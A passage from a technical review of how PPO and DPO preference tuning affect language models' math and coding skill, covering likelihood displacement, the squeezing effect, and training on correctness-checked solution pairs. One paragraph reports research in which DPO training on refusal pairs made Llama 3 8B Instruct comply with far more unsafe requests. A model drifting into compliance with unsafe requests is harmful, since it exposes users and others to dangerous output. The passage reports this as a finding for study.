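In a later test with the same prompts for both methods, PPO scored slightly below DPO on average across many skills. That average could hide a difference in math or coding. PPO ran for about 28 hours on two machines and DPO for about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. The developers had not tried to improve the reward model, and they thought more tuning might raise PPO's scores.

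PPO was slow for Tülu 2 as well. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, PPO training took three days, compared with nine hours for DPO. Generating new answers took more than 95% of PPO's training time.

### Llama 2 Chat and Starling

Widely used models such as Llama 2 Chat offer weaker evidence because their makers changed several things at once. Ivison and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat alongside its base model. The chat model scored lower than the base model in reasoning (24.7 versus 37.0) but higher in coding (36.9 versus 30.7).

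PPO was the last of three stages Meta used between the two models, after SFT and rejection sampling, and any of the three could have lowered or raised a score. The scoring rules may also have affected the results. On BIG-Bench Hard, the scoring program extracts the word after "So the answer is". If the phrase is missing, it treats the whole reply as the answer, so a chat model can lose credit for a correct answer that it phrases differently.

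The 70-billion-parameter version moved in the opposite direction. In the Tülu 2 team's earlier tests, it scored 59.0% on GSM8K, compared with 55.5% for the base model, a difference within the margin of error. On HumanEval, it scored 52.1%, compared with 60.1% for the base model. A consistent effect of PPO on math or coding should look similar at both sizes. The tests weren't identical, but Llama 2 Chat's results give little support for either a general loss or a general gain.

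Starling differs because its makers started from an existing chat model, OpenChat 3.5, so that is the right model to compare it with. According to the Hugging Face model card, they trained the first version, Starling-LM-7B-alpha, with advantage-induced policy alignment rather than PPO, though both methods use a reward model's scores.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 7.81 | 88.51 | 64.3 |
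| Starling-LM-7B-alpha | 8.09 | 91.99 | 63.9 |

Both chat scores rose, and the small drop on MMLU is within the margin of error. However, the comparison includes no separate math or coding test. A model can keep its MMLU score and still lose much of its math skill, as Llama 3 Instruct did after DPO, so this table can't show whether Starling kept OpenChat's math skill.

The second version did use PPO, with a 34-billion-parameter reward model. Zhu, Frick and colleagues report a GSM8K score of 66.6% in *Starling-LM-7B-beta*. They tuned the model from a later OpenChat release, OpenChat-3.5-0106, but give no score for that release. Comparing the second version with the base model, Mistral 7B, would be misleading because OpenChat's own tuning came between the two and could account for the entire difference.

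### When should PPO do better in theory?

In theory, PPO and DPO have the same goal and can reach the same best solution. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when a model is too limited to represent that solution. They first assume unlimited data and perfect training. They judge the result by the PPO goal described earlier, but with people's true preferences in place of the learned reward.

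| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model is too limited |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model can represent the best solution** | PPO and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well |
| **Language model is too limited** | PPO does at least as well | Either can win |

When only the language model is too limited, PPO can still use an accurate reward to search for the best answers the model can give. DPO instead fits the stored comparisons as closely as it can, which may lead to worse answers. When only the reward model is too limited, PPO inherits its mistakes, which DPO avoids.

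PPO and DPO also differ when data is limited. PPO uses a reward model, which only has to score a finished answer. DPO uses the language model's own token probabilities as the reward, so the model must learn how good each next token is, which depends on everything that could follow. On a math problem, this means estimating after every word how likely the solution is to turn out correct, rather than grading the complete solution.

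Shi and colleagues use a simple task with two-token answers to prove that DPO can need more data than training a reward model. Suppose each answer has $d$ features, but only $k$ of them affect the reward. With $n$ preference pairs, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$. With 1,000 features, of which 10 affect the reward, the first quantity is about one-fourteenth of the second, ignoring constant factors.

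However, the proof favors the reward model, because the faster rate requires searching for the best set of $k$ features, which is impractical with many features. For a more practical method, the guaranteed error is proportional to $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. With the same numbers and a million pairs, that is 0.0083, compared with 0.001 for DPO. The bound on DPO's error applies only when $n$ is at least roughly $d^2$, and in that range the practical method has no guaranteed advantage.

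Shi and colleagues also ran experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, on preferences about safe answers. With an accurate reward model and a partly frozen language model, reinforcement learning beat a version of DPO that samples new answers during training. With a weak reward model and a fully trainable language model, DPO did better. When they reduced the training data from 9,000 pairs to 1,000, a separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO did. None of these experiments involved math or code.

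They cite Ivison and colleagues' results as support. The GSM8K scores fit, since a larger reward model brought a larger gain, but the coding scores fit less well because they did not improve with the larger reward model. The assumption of perfect training also excludes failures like the one with Llama 3.

A more basic limit is that the theory measures how well a model satisfies preferences, not whether it solves problems correctly. If GPT-4 gives a high grade to a wrong solution, a more accurate reward model will learn to reward that solution.

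## Why can preference tuning damage step-by-step answers?

DPO can make a correct answer less likely even while the loss falls. The loss depends only on the difference in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers, so it falls even if both become less likely, provided the rejected one drops further. Several groups see this as a cause of lost reasoning skill, and it might explain results like Llama 3 Instruct's 18.9-point drop on GSM8K. A simpler explanation is that chat preferences reward length and polish more than correct results.

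### The same loss for different models

As before, $h(y)$ is the change in answer $y$'s log-probability since training began, and the loss starts at 0.693. Suppose the chosen answer's log-probability then falls by 4 and the rejected one's by 35. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1\,[-4 - (-35)]\big) = -\log \sigma(3.1) \approx 0.044$$

The loss has dropped by 94%, yet the chosen answer is $e^4$, or about 55, times less likely than before. Any other pair of changes that differ by 31 gives the same loss:

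| Change in chosen answer | Change in rejected answer | DPO loss | Chosen answer is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −35 | 0.044 | 55 times less likely |
| 0 | −31 | 0.044 | as likely as before |
| +4 | −27 | 0.044 | 55 times more likely |

How much a 55-fold drop in an answer's probability matters depends on where in the answer it occurs. If it is spread evenly over a 100-token solution, each token becomes 4% less likely, and the model will usually write the same thing as before. If it all falls on one number that had a 90% probability, the model will write that number only 1.6% of the time.

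### Pairs that differ in one token

An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If the chosen answer is "2+2=4" and the rejected one is "2+2=5", the tokens of "2+2=" contribute the same amount to both sums and cancel in the difference. DPO therefore trains only the last digit, which is useful here because that digit is the only mistake.

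DPO can damage step-by-step answers when the preferred and rejected answers continue with the same word after they differ. If "2+2=4 apples" is preferred to "2+2=5 apples", DPO makes "apples" more likely after the 4 and less likely after the 5. The network processes the two contexts in almost the same way, so lowering the word's probability in one also tends to lower it in the other. In a long solution with an early slip, this applies to every later step that the two answers share.

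*Smaug* (Pal and colleagues, 2024) studied pairs of answers that differ by a single token. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports that *Smaug* suggested DPO makes chosen answers less likely when the two answers differ by only a few edits.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement for when the chosen answers' average log-probability falls while the loss improves. Probabilities must sum to one, so other answers become more likely. The displacement is benign if these answers are just as good, and catastrophic if they mean something different or opposite.

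They showed that this can happen with one prompt and one-word answers. After brief SFT, they trained three models with DPO to prefer one word to another. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over ten prompts, fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point. "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. Some shifts were harmless, such as from "Yes" to "yes".

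The cause is how a language model scores words. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and has another list, or vector, for each word. To score a word, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Words with higher scores get higher probabilities.

Suppose the vectors have just two entries: (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which is (−1, 1). One full step in that direction lowers the score of "No" by 1 and "Never" by 3, but raises the score of "Yes" by 3.

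| Word | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 85% | −1 | 24% |
| Never | 10% | −3 | 0.4% |
| Yes | 5% | +3 | 76% |

Training made "No" much more likely than "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has become more likely than either. Shifting the model from "Never" toward the milder "No" also shifted it toward "Yes".

For full answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how much displacement a pair will cause, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

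$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

$H_c$ is the sum of the model's hidden states over the tokens of the chosen answer, and $H_r$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The first term is large when the model represents the two answers similarly. It also grows with the length of the rejected answer, because nearly all hidden states point in broadly similar directions.

They tested the score by running DPO on separate groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs. The chosen answers' log-probability fell further in groups with higher CHES scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits between the two answers, which Pal and colleagues proposed as the cause, barely predicted these changes. That weakens Pal and colleagues' explanation for ordinary chat data. But different models wrote UltraFeedback's answers, so few pairs are likely to be as close as "2+2=4" and "2+2=5".

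The most serious damage appeared in refusals. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the model was often trained to prefer one refusal over another, which made it more likely to comply with unsafe requests.

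The equivalent failure in math would be if training on a pair of correct solutions made a wrong one more likely. Razin and colleagues didn't test for that. They think displacement is often harmless in general assistant training, given how often DPO improves benchmark scores.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains where the lost probability goes. When training lowers a rejected token's score, it also raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so a token that is already very likely gains the most. This can reduce the probability of all the other tokens, including the chosen one.

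The table shows the effect of one large training step, with a step size of 1, that penalizes only the rejected token. The rejected token is already very unlikely in the first case and common in the second.

| Token | Unlikely rejected token: before | After | Common rejected token: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 80% | 88.7% | 40% | 57.2% |
| Chosen token | 15% | 8.7% | 15% | 16.7% |
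| Another token | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5% | 5.0% |
| Rejected token | 0.1% | 0.02% | 40% | 21.0% |

In the first case, the rejected token already had almost no probability, so the leading token's gain comes mostly from the chosen token. In the second, the probability comes from the rejected token, and the chosen token gains slightly.

DPO also pushes the chosen token up, which the table leaves out. At the first token where two answers differ, this push exactly cancels the rise in the leading token's score, at least in a model where the scores can move freely. After that point, the preceding text differs between the answers, so the two effects no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland prove the squeezing effect for a simple classifier and acknowledge that it is more complicated in a real language model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*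 (2026) uses the same simplified setting, on the grounds that several of its effects also appear in real fine-tuning.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in six small models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and rephrasings of both all became less likely. To find out what became more likely, they built a string from the model's most likely next token at each position of the chosen answer. The string's log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

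That string may not be a sensible answer, because each of its tokens continues the chosen text, not the string's earlier tokens. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), reports that overtrained models can get stuck on common phrases. One model repeated "thank you for using me!" many times in a single reply.

A model stuck in this way couldn't finish a math problem. But eight passes are far more than the three used for Tülu 2 or the single pass after which math scores fell in the SimPO comparison.

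The squeezing effect should also be weaker when the model writes its own rejected answers, because it already assigns them a high probability. The GSM8K results don't fit that prediction well, since Llama 3 Instruct lost the most after training on its own answers, while Tülu 2 showed no clear loss after training on answers from other models. Squeezing may still occur in both cases, but it can't by itself explain which models lost math skill.

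Making rejected answers less likely may also help. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that this may contribute to DPO's advantage over SFT on unfamiliar prompts.

### Can DPO favor an answer that is not in the data?

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that every solution PPO can find also minimizes the DPO loss, but that DPO has other solutions PPO can't reach. Their counterexample has one prompt and three possible answers. In the only training pair, answer 1 is preferred to answer 2.

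| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A possible DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If $a$ and $b$ are the new probabilities of answers 1 and 2, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$. It reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. DPO can therefore give 90% of the probability to answer 3, which is not in the data. PPO's best solution only rescales the reference model's probabilities, so the probability of answer 3 stays at zero.

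The proof depends on answer 3 having a reference probability of zero. Real language models give every sequence at least a tiny probability, so PPO can also amplify a bad answer if the reward model scores it too highly. Suppose the reference probability of answer 3 were 0.1% and the other two answers shared the rest equally. At $\beta = 0.1$, PPO would make answer 3 nine times as likely as answer 1 if its reward were only 0.84 points higher.

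In practice, PPO has an advantage because it can sample answer 3 and score it during training, while DPO never trains on it. In a test with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one answer that was missing from the data, from 0.11 in the reference model to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some missing answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low.

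Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) point out in *3D-Properties* that the theorem compares possible end points of training but doesn't show that training will reach them. They tracked training from start to finish in a toy model with four prompts and ten answers. The chosen answers gained probability at first, then lost some of it to answers that were not in the data.

Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to unequal gradients. If the chosen answer is 20 times as likely as the rejected one, the gradient with respect to the rejected answer's probability is 20 times as large. But DPO's gradients with respect to the two answers' log-probabilities are equal and opposite, so the ratio can't explain the decline. The toy experiment does show that the decline can happen.

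### Correct answers are few

Yuan and colleagues connected these changes to reasoning skill while training their Eurus models. They applied DPO, KTO and noise contrastive alignment (NCA) separately to the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model and tracked the implicit reward of an answer, $\beta h(y)$, which is negative if training has made the answer less likely.

DPO, KTO and NCA all widened the gap between the rewards for chosen and rejected answers. The reward for chosen answers fell below zero under DPO, but rose and stayed positive under KTO and NCA. DPO lowered the model's average score on reasoning tests, while the other two methods raised it. When Yuan and colleagues tried DPO on the 70-billion-parameter model, the rewards fell without limit and training failed.

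They suggest that an answer's absolute likelihood matters more in reasoning than in chat. A request for travel advice has many good replies, so probability lost by one can easily move to another. A math problem has far more wrong answers than right ones, so probability lost by a right answer is more likely to move to a wrong one.

This is plausible for individual steps in a solution. There are many ways to introduce the calculation "16 − 3 − 4 =", but only 9 is a correct answer. Errors also accumulate. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes eight steps correctly 85% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 66%. This could explain why DPO hardly changed scores on MMLU, where a model only has to pick a letter, but lowered them on GSM8K.

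The evidence for the hypothesis is thin. KTO has the highest final reward on chosen answers, followed by NCA and then DPO, and the methods' average scores follow the same order. But with three methods, the orders would match by chance one time in six, and the methods differ in more than their effect on chosen answers. A chosen solution can also become less likely because the model now prefers a different correct wording. Checking this would require sampling new solutions during training and measuring what share are correct.

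### Style and length instead of correctness

The preference labels, rather than the DPO loss, could cause the damage. Because nobody checked UltraFeedback's math answers, a long, polished solution with an arithmetic error can get a higher grade than a short, correct one. DPO then makes the correct solution less likely, even though the loss is working as designed.

Preference tuning could damage answers even if every math label were correct, because most chat pairs don't involve calculation. These pairs may teach a model to add explanations, headings or friendly remarks, which do little harm in chat but can disrupt a task that needs a short, exact reply.

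If bad labels are the main cause, DPO should do little harm with pairs sorted by correctness, and chat labels should also do harm under PPO. In the Eurus work, DPO lowered reasoning scores even though much of its data paired correct with incorrect solutions, which counts against the first prediction. The rest of the data came from UltraFeedback, so chat labels may still have contributed. Ivison and colleagues' comparison counts against the second prediction, because PPO preserved coding skill even with labels that led to losses under DPO.

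Labels still seem to matter, since Llama 3 Instruct lost less math skill when Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to choose the pairs. But that reward model may also have chosen pairs whose answers were easier to tell apart, which would reduce likelihood displacement. Neither explanation accounts for Geng and colleagues' finding that DPO raised math scores using pairs nobody had sorted by correctness.

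### Does adding an SFT loss help?

The most common remedy is to train the model to imitate the chosen answer at the same time:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalizes a drop in the chosen answer's probability. In the example with a loss of 0.044, the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 4. At $\lambda = 0.5$, that drop adds 2 to the total loss, about three times the reduction in the DPO term. Leaving the chosen answer's log-probability unchanged and lowering the rejected answer's by 31 would have reduced the DPO term by the same amount without increasing the SFT term. Many implementations divide the SFT term by the answer's length, so for a 100-token answer the same drop would add only 0.02.

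In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals. Running DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did.

The best evidence that an imitation term helps preserve math skill is the SimPO comparison, in which methods with the term kept more of both Llama 3 models' GSM8K skill than methods without it. The term doesn't always prevent losses, since RRHF, which includes it, caused the largest loss on Mistral SFT. Its effect also depends on the quality of the chosen answers. In Geng and colleagues' tests, imitating weaker models' answers lowered Llama 3.1's math scores.

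In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Ye Yuan (2026; not the Lifan Yuan who led the Eurus study) tested how much skill a model loses when DPO includes an SFT term. The study trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings, with log-probabilities averaged per token and an SFT term with $\lambda = 0.5$. It repeated the training with eight random seeds and tested the model on three tasks of 160 questions each.

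| Task | Required output | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Company code, section and date | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 |
| Tool call | A function name and its arguments in JSON, a structured data format | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 |
| Routing | One of five labels | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 |

Before running six of the eight seeds, Yuan wrote a plan that counted a result as no meaningful change only if its 90% confidence intervals lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Extraction met this criterion. The tool-call task narrowly failed because one interval reached −5.31, and routing failed by a wide margin. The plan's dates come from Yuan's own records, and the code first became public in October 2026.

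In a pilot run, Yuan found that the scoring rule had made extraction appear to collapse during training. At one checkpoint, the average score was 61.6% under exact matching. Most of the apparent errors were answers such as "1" instead of "Item 1", and accepting both forms raised the score to 98.8%. Yuan fixed the rule before the main study.

This can't explain the routing loss. At its worst, the model invented labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2" in about 20% of its replies. By the end of training, that had dropped to 11%, but the model was choosing the wrong one of the five valid labels in 26% of cases.

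The chosen answers stayed about as likely as before throughout. At least 96% of the growth in the gap between chosen and rejected answers came from the rejected ones becoming less likely. A model can therefore lose skill on a task without likelihood displacement in its training pairs. Yuan didn't run DPO without the SFT term, so we can't tell from this study whether the term reduced the damage or contributed to it.

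Style may have contributed to the decline. In 378 of the 549 pairs, the chosen answer was a detailed analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected one was a shortened version of about 90 words without the numbers and dates. Routing, which requires a single label, was furthest from the style of the chosen answers and declined most. Extraction also requires a short reply but barely declined, perhaps because its questions drew on many of the same filings as the training pairs.

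The study doesn't show what would happen to GSM8K scores. None of the tasks involved solving a problem in steps, and Yuan trained only 0.034% of the model's parameters, using small add-on matrices.

### Looking inside the models

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, looked for damage in models' hidden states. They applied six preference-tuning methods to three small open assistants, using versions of UltraFeedback. For each tuned model, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell chosen answers from rejected ones using the model's hidden states.

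After DPO, the probe did worse than before on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. After KTO it did better, and PPO left its accuracy roughly unchanged. It would be easy to read this as evidence that DPO damages reasoning, but the models' MT-Bench grades don't support that:

| Model | Math before DPO | Math after DPO | Coding before DPO | Coding after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.25 | 8.60 | 4.80 | 5.15 |
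| Qwen3 4B | 8.45 | 8.85 | 6.50 | 6.45 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 7.30 | 7.10 | 4.75 | 4.10 |

Math grades rose slightly on both models where the probe got worse. The clearest fall was in coding on SmolLM3, which is not one of those two models. Each grade comes from at most 20 answers, so most of these changes could be chance. The probe also measures whether a model's hidden states distinguish preferred answers, not whether the model can calculate.

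ORPO caused a much larger change, cutting Llama 3.2's math grade from 8.25 to 2.75 and lowering its grades in every other category. But in the SimPO comparison, ORPO kept most of Llama 3's math skill. Sinha and colleagues don't establish why it failed on Llama 3.2. Because grades fell in every category, the failure looks more like a training run that went wrong than a specific loss of reasoning.

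## Do preference pairs sorted by correctness improve math and code?

Preference pairs sorted by correctness usually improve math, but the gain depends heavily on which model wrote the solutions and when. Llama 2 70B Chat gained 26 points on GSM8K after four rounds of training on its own right and wrong solutions, while Eurus 7B got worse after DPO on solutions from other models. The evidence for code is weaker, and most models that had already been trained as assistants did not improve.

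Researchers make these pairs by having a model write several solutions to each problem. A program checks each solution, comparing the final answer with a known one for math and running unit tests for code. A solution that passes is labeled "chosen" and paired with a "rejected" one that fails, so nobody has to judge which reads better.

A problem yields no pair if its solutions are all correct or all wrong. The check also covers only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning passes if it ends on the right number. If each sample on a hard problem has a 2% chance of passing this way, the chance that at least one does is 8% with four samples and 28% with 16. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found that extra samples help less and less in math while raising this risk. Their method repairs failed solutions instead of searching for rare correct ones. It matched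 or beat DPO with 16 samples per problem while using about a fifth of the compute.

### Eurus: correct labels, other models' solutions

Yuan and colleagues took math, coding and logic problems from 12 existing datasets and kept those that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not solve. Several models wrote the solutions, and GPT-4 Turbo took over when cheaper ones kept failing. After a wrong attempt, a model could try again with criticism from GPT-4, for up to five turns. This produced 220,000 preference pairs covering 86,000 problems.

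For preference tuning, they added 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. About three-fifths of the training pairs therefore carried GPT-4's grades and not a correctness check.

| Model | HumanEval, pass@1 | MBPP | LeetCode | MATH | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B after SFT | 55.5 | 59.1 | 20.0 | 32.6 | 52.1 |
| DPO | 50.6 | 52.1 | 8.3 | 28.3 | 51.0 |
| KTO | 56.1 | 58.6 | 18.9 | 33.2 | 55.0 |
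| NCA | 55.5 | 60.2 | 14.4 | 34.2 | 54.9 |
| Eurus 70B after SFT | 75.6 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 40.6 | 58.1 |
| DPO | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| KTO | 76.8 | 68.2 | 26.1 | 41.3 | 62.2 |
| NCA | 79.3 | 71.9 | 33.3 | 41.7 | 62.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.8 | 82.5 | 23.3 | 37.8 | 61.2 |

The 4.9-point drop on HumanEval after DPO could be chance, but the losses on other tests are too large for that. The 7B model solved 15 LeetCode problems after DPO, down from 36, and lost 4.3 points on MATH. But it improved at solving problems over several turns, from 28.4% to 32.4% in math and from 15.4% to 20.6% in coding. The SFT stage had used only single-turn solutions, so Yuan and colleagues attribute part of such gains to the new data rather than the training method.

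KTO and NCA raised math scores at both model sizes. The gains on GSM-Plus are the most convincing, at 2.8 to 4.7 points. On MATH, only NCA's 1.6-point gain at 7B exceeds the margin of error.

Neither method clearly helped with code. NCA raised the HumanEval score from 75.6% to 79.3%, but this gain of six problems is within the margin of error, and the MBPP score fell. KTO lowered the 70B model's scores on both MBPP and LeetCode.

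SFT on correct solutions had already brought the 70B model to GPT-3.5's level on HumanEval and MATH, and put it 10 points ahead on LeetCode. Preference tuning added little to these scores.

### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, got much larger gains from Llama 2 70B Chat, Meta's PPO-trained assistant. They used only the roughly 7,500 GSM8K training problems and repeated one loop:

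1. The current model writes 30 solutions to each problem.
2. A program marks each final answer right or wrong.
3. The program forms up to 10 pairs per problem, or about 55,000 to 60,000 pairs in all.
4. Training on the pairs produces the model for the next round.

If the model never solved a problem, the human-written solution from GSM8K could serve as the chosen answer.

Pang and colleagues added the imitation term discussed earlier to the DPO loss, dividing it by the chosen solution's length in tokens and setting its weight to 1. Each round used the previous round's model as the reference model.

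The added imitation term has a constant gradient, while DPO's shrinks as training separates the two answers. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's gradient with respect to the chosen solution's log-probability starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.004 once the log-probability gap between the answers has grown by 31. For a 100-token solution, the imitation term's gradient stays at 0.01, so it is a fifth the size of DPO's at the start and more than twice the size by that point.

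Pang and colleagues repeated the experiment with MATH and with ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Llama 2 70B Chat | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO without the imitation term | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
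| DPO with the term, round 1 | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 86.2 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 20.8 | 86.7 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | not run | not run |

The third and fifth rows use the same pairs, so comparing them isolates the effect of the imitation term, which added 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH. Without it, the chosen solutions became less likely during training on GSM8K, which is the problem the previous section described. Running SFT first did not make up for leaving the term out, as DPO after SFT scored 4.9 points lower on GSM8K and 6.3 lower on MATH than SFT alone.

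The rejected solutions helped too, at least on GSM8K, where the first round beat SFT on the chosen solutions by 7.9 points. On MATH the lead was only 0.9 points, within the margin of error, and it took further rounds to clearly beat SFT.

Generating new samples improved accuracy more than making extra pairs from the old ones. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while running a second round with new samples instead raised it to 78.0%. The gains shrank quickly in later rounds, and Pang and colleagues suspect that improvement is limited because every round used the same problems.

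Some of the improvement could come from the model learning the answer format, since the program looks for the words "Final answer". But this probably explains little of the GSM8K gain. Ivison and colleagues accept the last number in any reply and measured 59.0% for the untrained model, close to the 55.6% here.

Training on the right kind of problem brought the model's final GSM8K score level with the 80.8% that *DeepSeekMath* reports for GPT-3.5. On MATH, a harder test, the model was still 13 points behind.

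### Pairing single steps

A wrong solution often begins correctly, but ordinary DPO lowers the probability of the whole solution, including the good steps before the first mistake. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares two versions of a single step.

One problem is to find the smallest positive $x$ for which $x + 4609$ and 2104 leave the same remainder when divided by 12. The model correctly reduced this to finding the remainder of −2505. It then added 12 × 210 and got 30 instead of 15, which led to the wrong answer, 6.

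GPT-4 or a person finds the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected step. The model then generates several continuations from the last correct step, and the pipeline keeps those that reach the known answer. The first step of one of these becomes the chosen step. In the example, the chosen step is to divide −2505 by 12, get a remainder of −9 and add 12 to reach 3, the right answer.

The loss is the same as in DPO, but it compares the two steps instead of two whole solutions. The model computes each step's probability given the problem and the earlier correct steps, so the loss neither rewards nor penalizes those earlier steps. The loss also leaves out the text after the mistake, which avoids the damage to words that both solutions share.

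Training on about 10,000 such pairs with Step-DPO raised Qwen2-72B-Instruct's score from 69.4% to 70.8% on MATH and from 92.4% to 94.0% on GSM8K. Both gains are just outside the margin of error. Lai and colleagues measured the starting scores with their own prompt. Alibaba's published scores for the model before Step-DPO are lower, at 59.7% and 91.1%. Measured from those, the gain on MATH would be 11 points, but most of it comes from the prompt.

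This also weakens the comparison with closed assistants. The tuned model beat the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 64.3% on MATH, but so did the untuned one. The table of results also mistakenly lists GPT-3.5 Turbo at 42.5% on MATH and 92.0% on GSM8K, which are GPT-4's scores in other publications.

Lai and colleagues tested eight models, and all of them improved on MATH, by 1.0 to 3.0 points. The largest gains were in models with at least 70 billion parameters. Gains this small are more believable when all eight models improve than when only one is tested.

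Lai and colleagues compared Step-DPO directly with ordinary DPO using 5,000 pairs. On the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 after SFT, DPO raised the MATH score from 61.7% to 62.5%, and Step-DPO raised it to 64.1%. At 7 billion parameters, DPO scored 55.0% and Step-DPO 55.8%, too close to separate. They also stress that the model should write the corrected step itself, because its own corrections led to a score of 55.8% and GPT-4's to 55.1%, but that difference could easily be chance.

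Finding the first wrong step is the expensive part. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues criticize relying on people or GPT-4 to find it, and instead train a separate model to score every step. Other groups estimate a step's quality by searching over many possible continuations, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025).

### Pairs of passing and failing programs

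Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, tested five open models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Each had a pretrained version and its maker's Instruct version. For each model, they built about 33,000 to 70,000 pairs from programs the model had written. Each pair had one program that passed when executed and one that failed.

Both versions first went through SFT on the passing programs, then through either DPO or BoNBoN, which trains the model to imitate the best sample and also contrasts the best sample with the worst. The table gives HumanEval pass@1.

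| Model | Pretrained | After DPO | After BoNBoN | Instruct | After DPO | After BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 72.0 | 73.8 | 75.0 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.2 | 53.0 | 51.8 | 61.0 | 56.1 | 54.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 39.0 | 37.2 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 33.5 | 34.1 | 36.6 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 46.3 | 43.9 | 41.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 69.5 |

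Only one model, the pretrained Llama 3 8B, clearly improved on HumanEval, which tests whether programs work. SFT raised its score from 37.2% to 47.0%, and DPO added 6.0 points, a gain within the margin of error. The final score was still 8 points below that of Meta's Instruct version.

None of the Instruct models improved clearly. BoNBoN raised none of the five, despite its imitation component. On MBPP, DPO changed the Instruct models' scores by less than 2 points in either direction.

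CodeLlama's pretrained score of 3.0% on HumanEval is suspicious, because the same model scored 55.6% on MBPP. The prompt or the format may have caused the low score, and Llama 3's large gain could also partly reflect a better format.

Other experiments were more favorable. *Code-Optimise* (2024) also paired a model's own passing and failing programs, and found that DPO improved correctness more consistently than SFT, which barely helped. *CodeDPO* (2024) took its programs and tests from a stronger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2. It reports a HumanEval score of 83.5% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and a relative improvement of 36.1% for StarCoder2-7B. A relative improvement looks larger when the starting score is low, and part of the gain could come from learning from a stronger model's programs.

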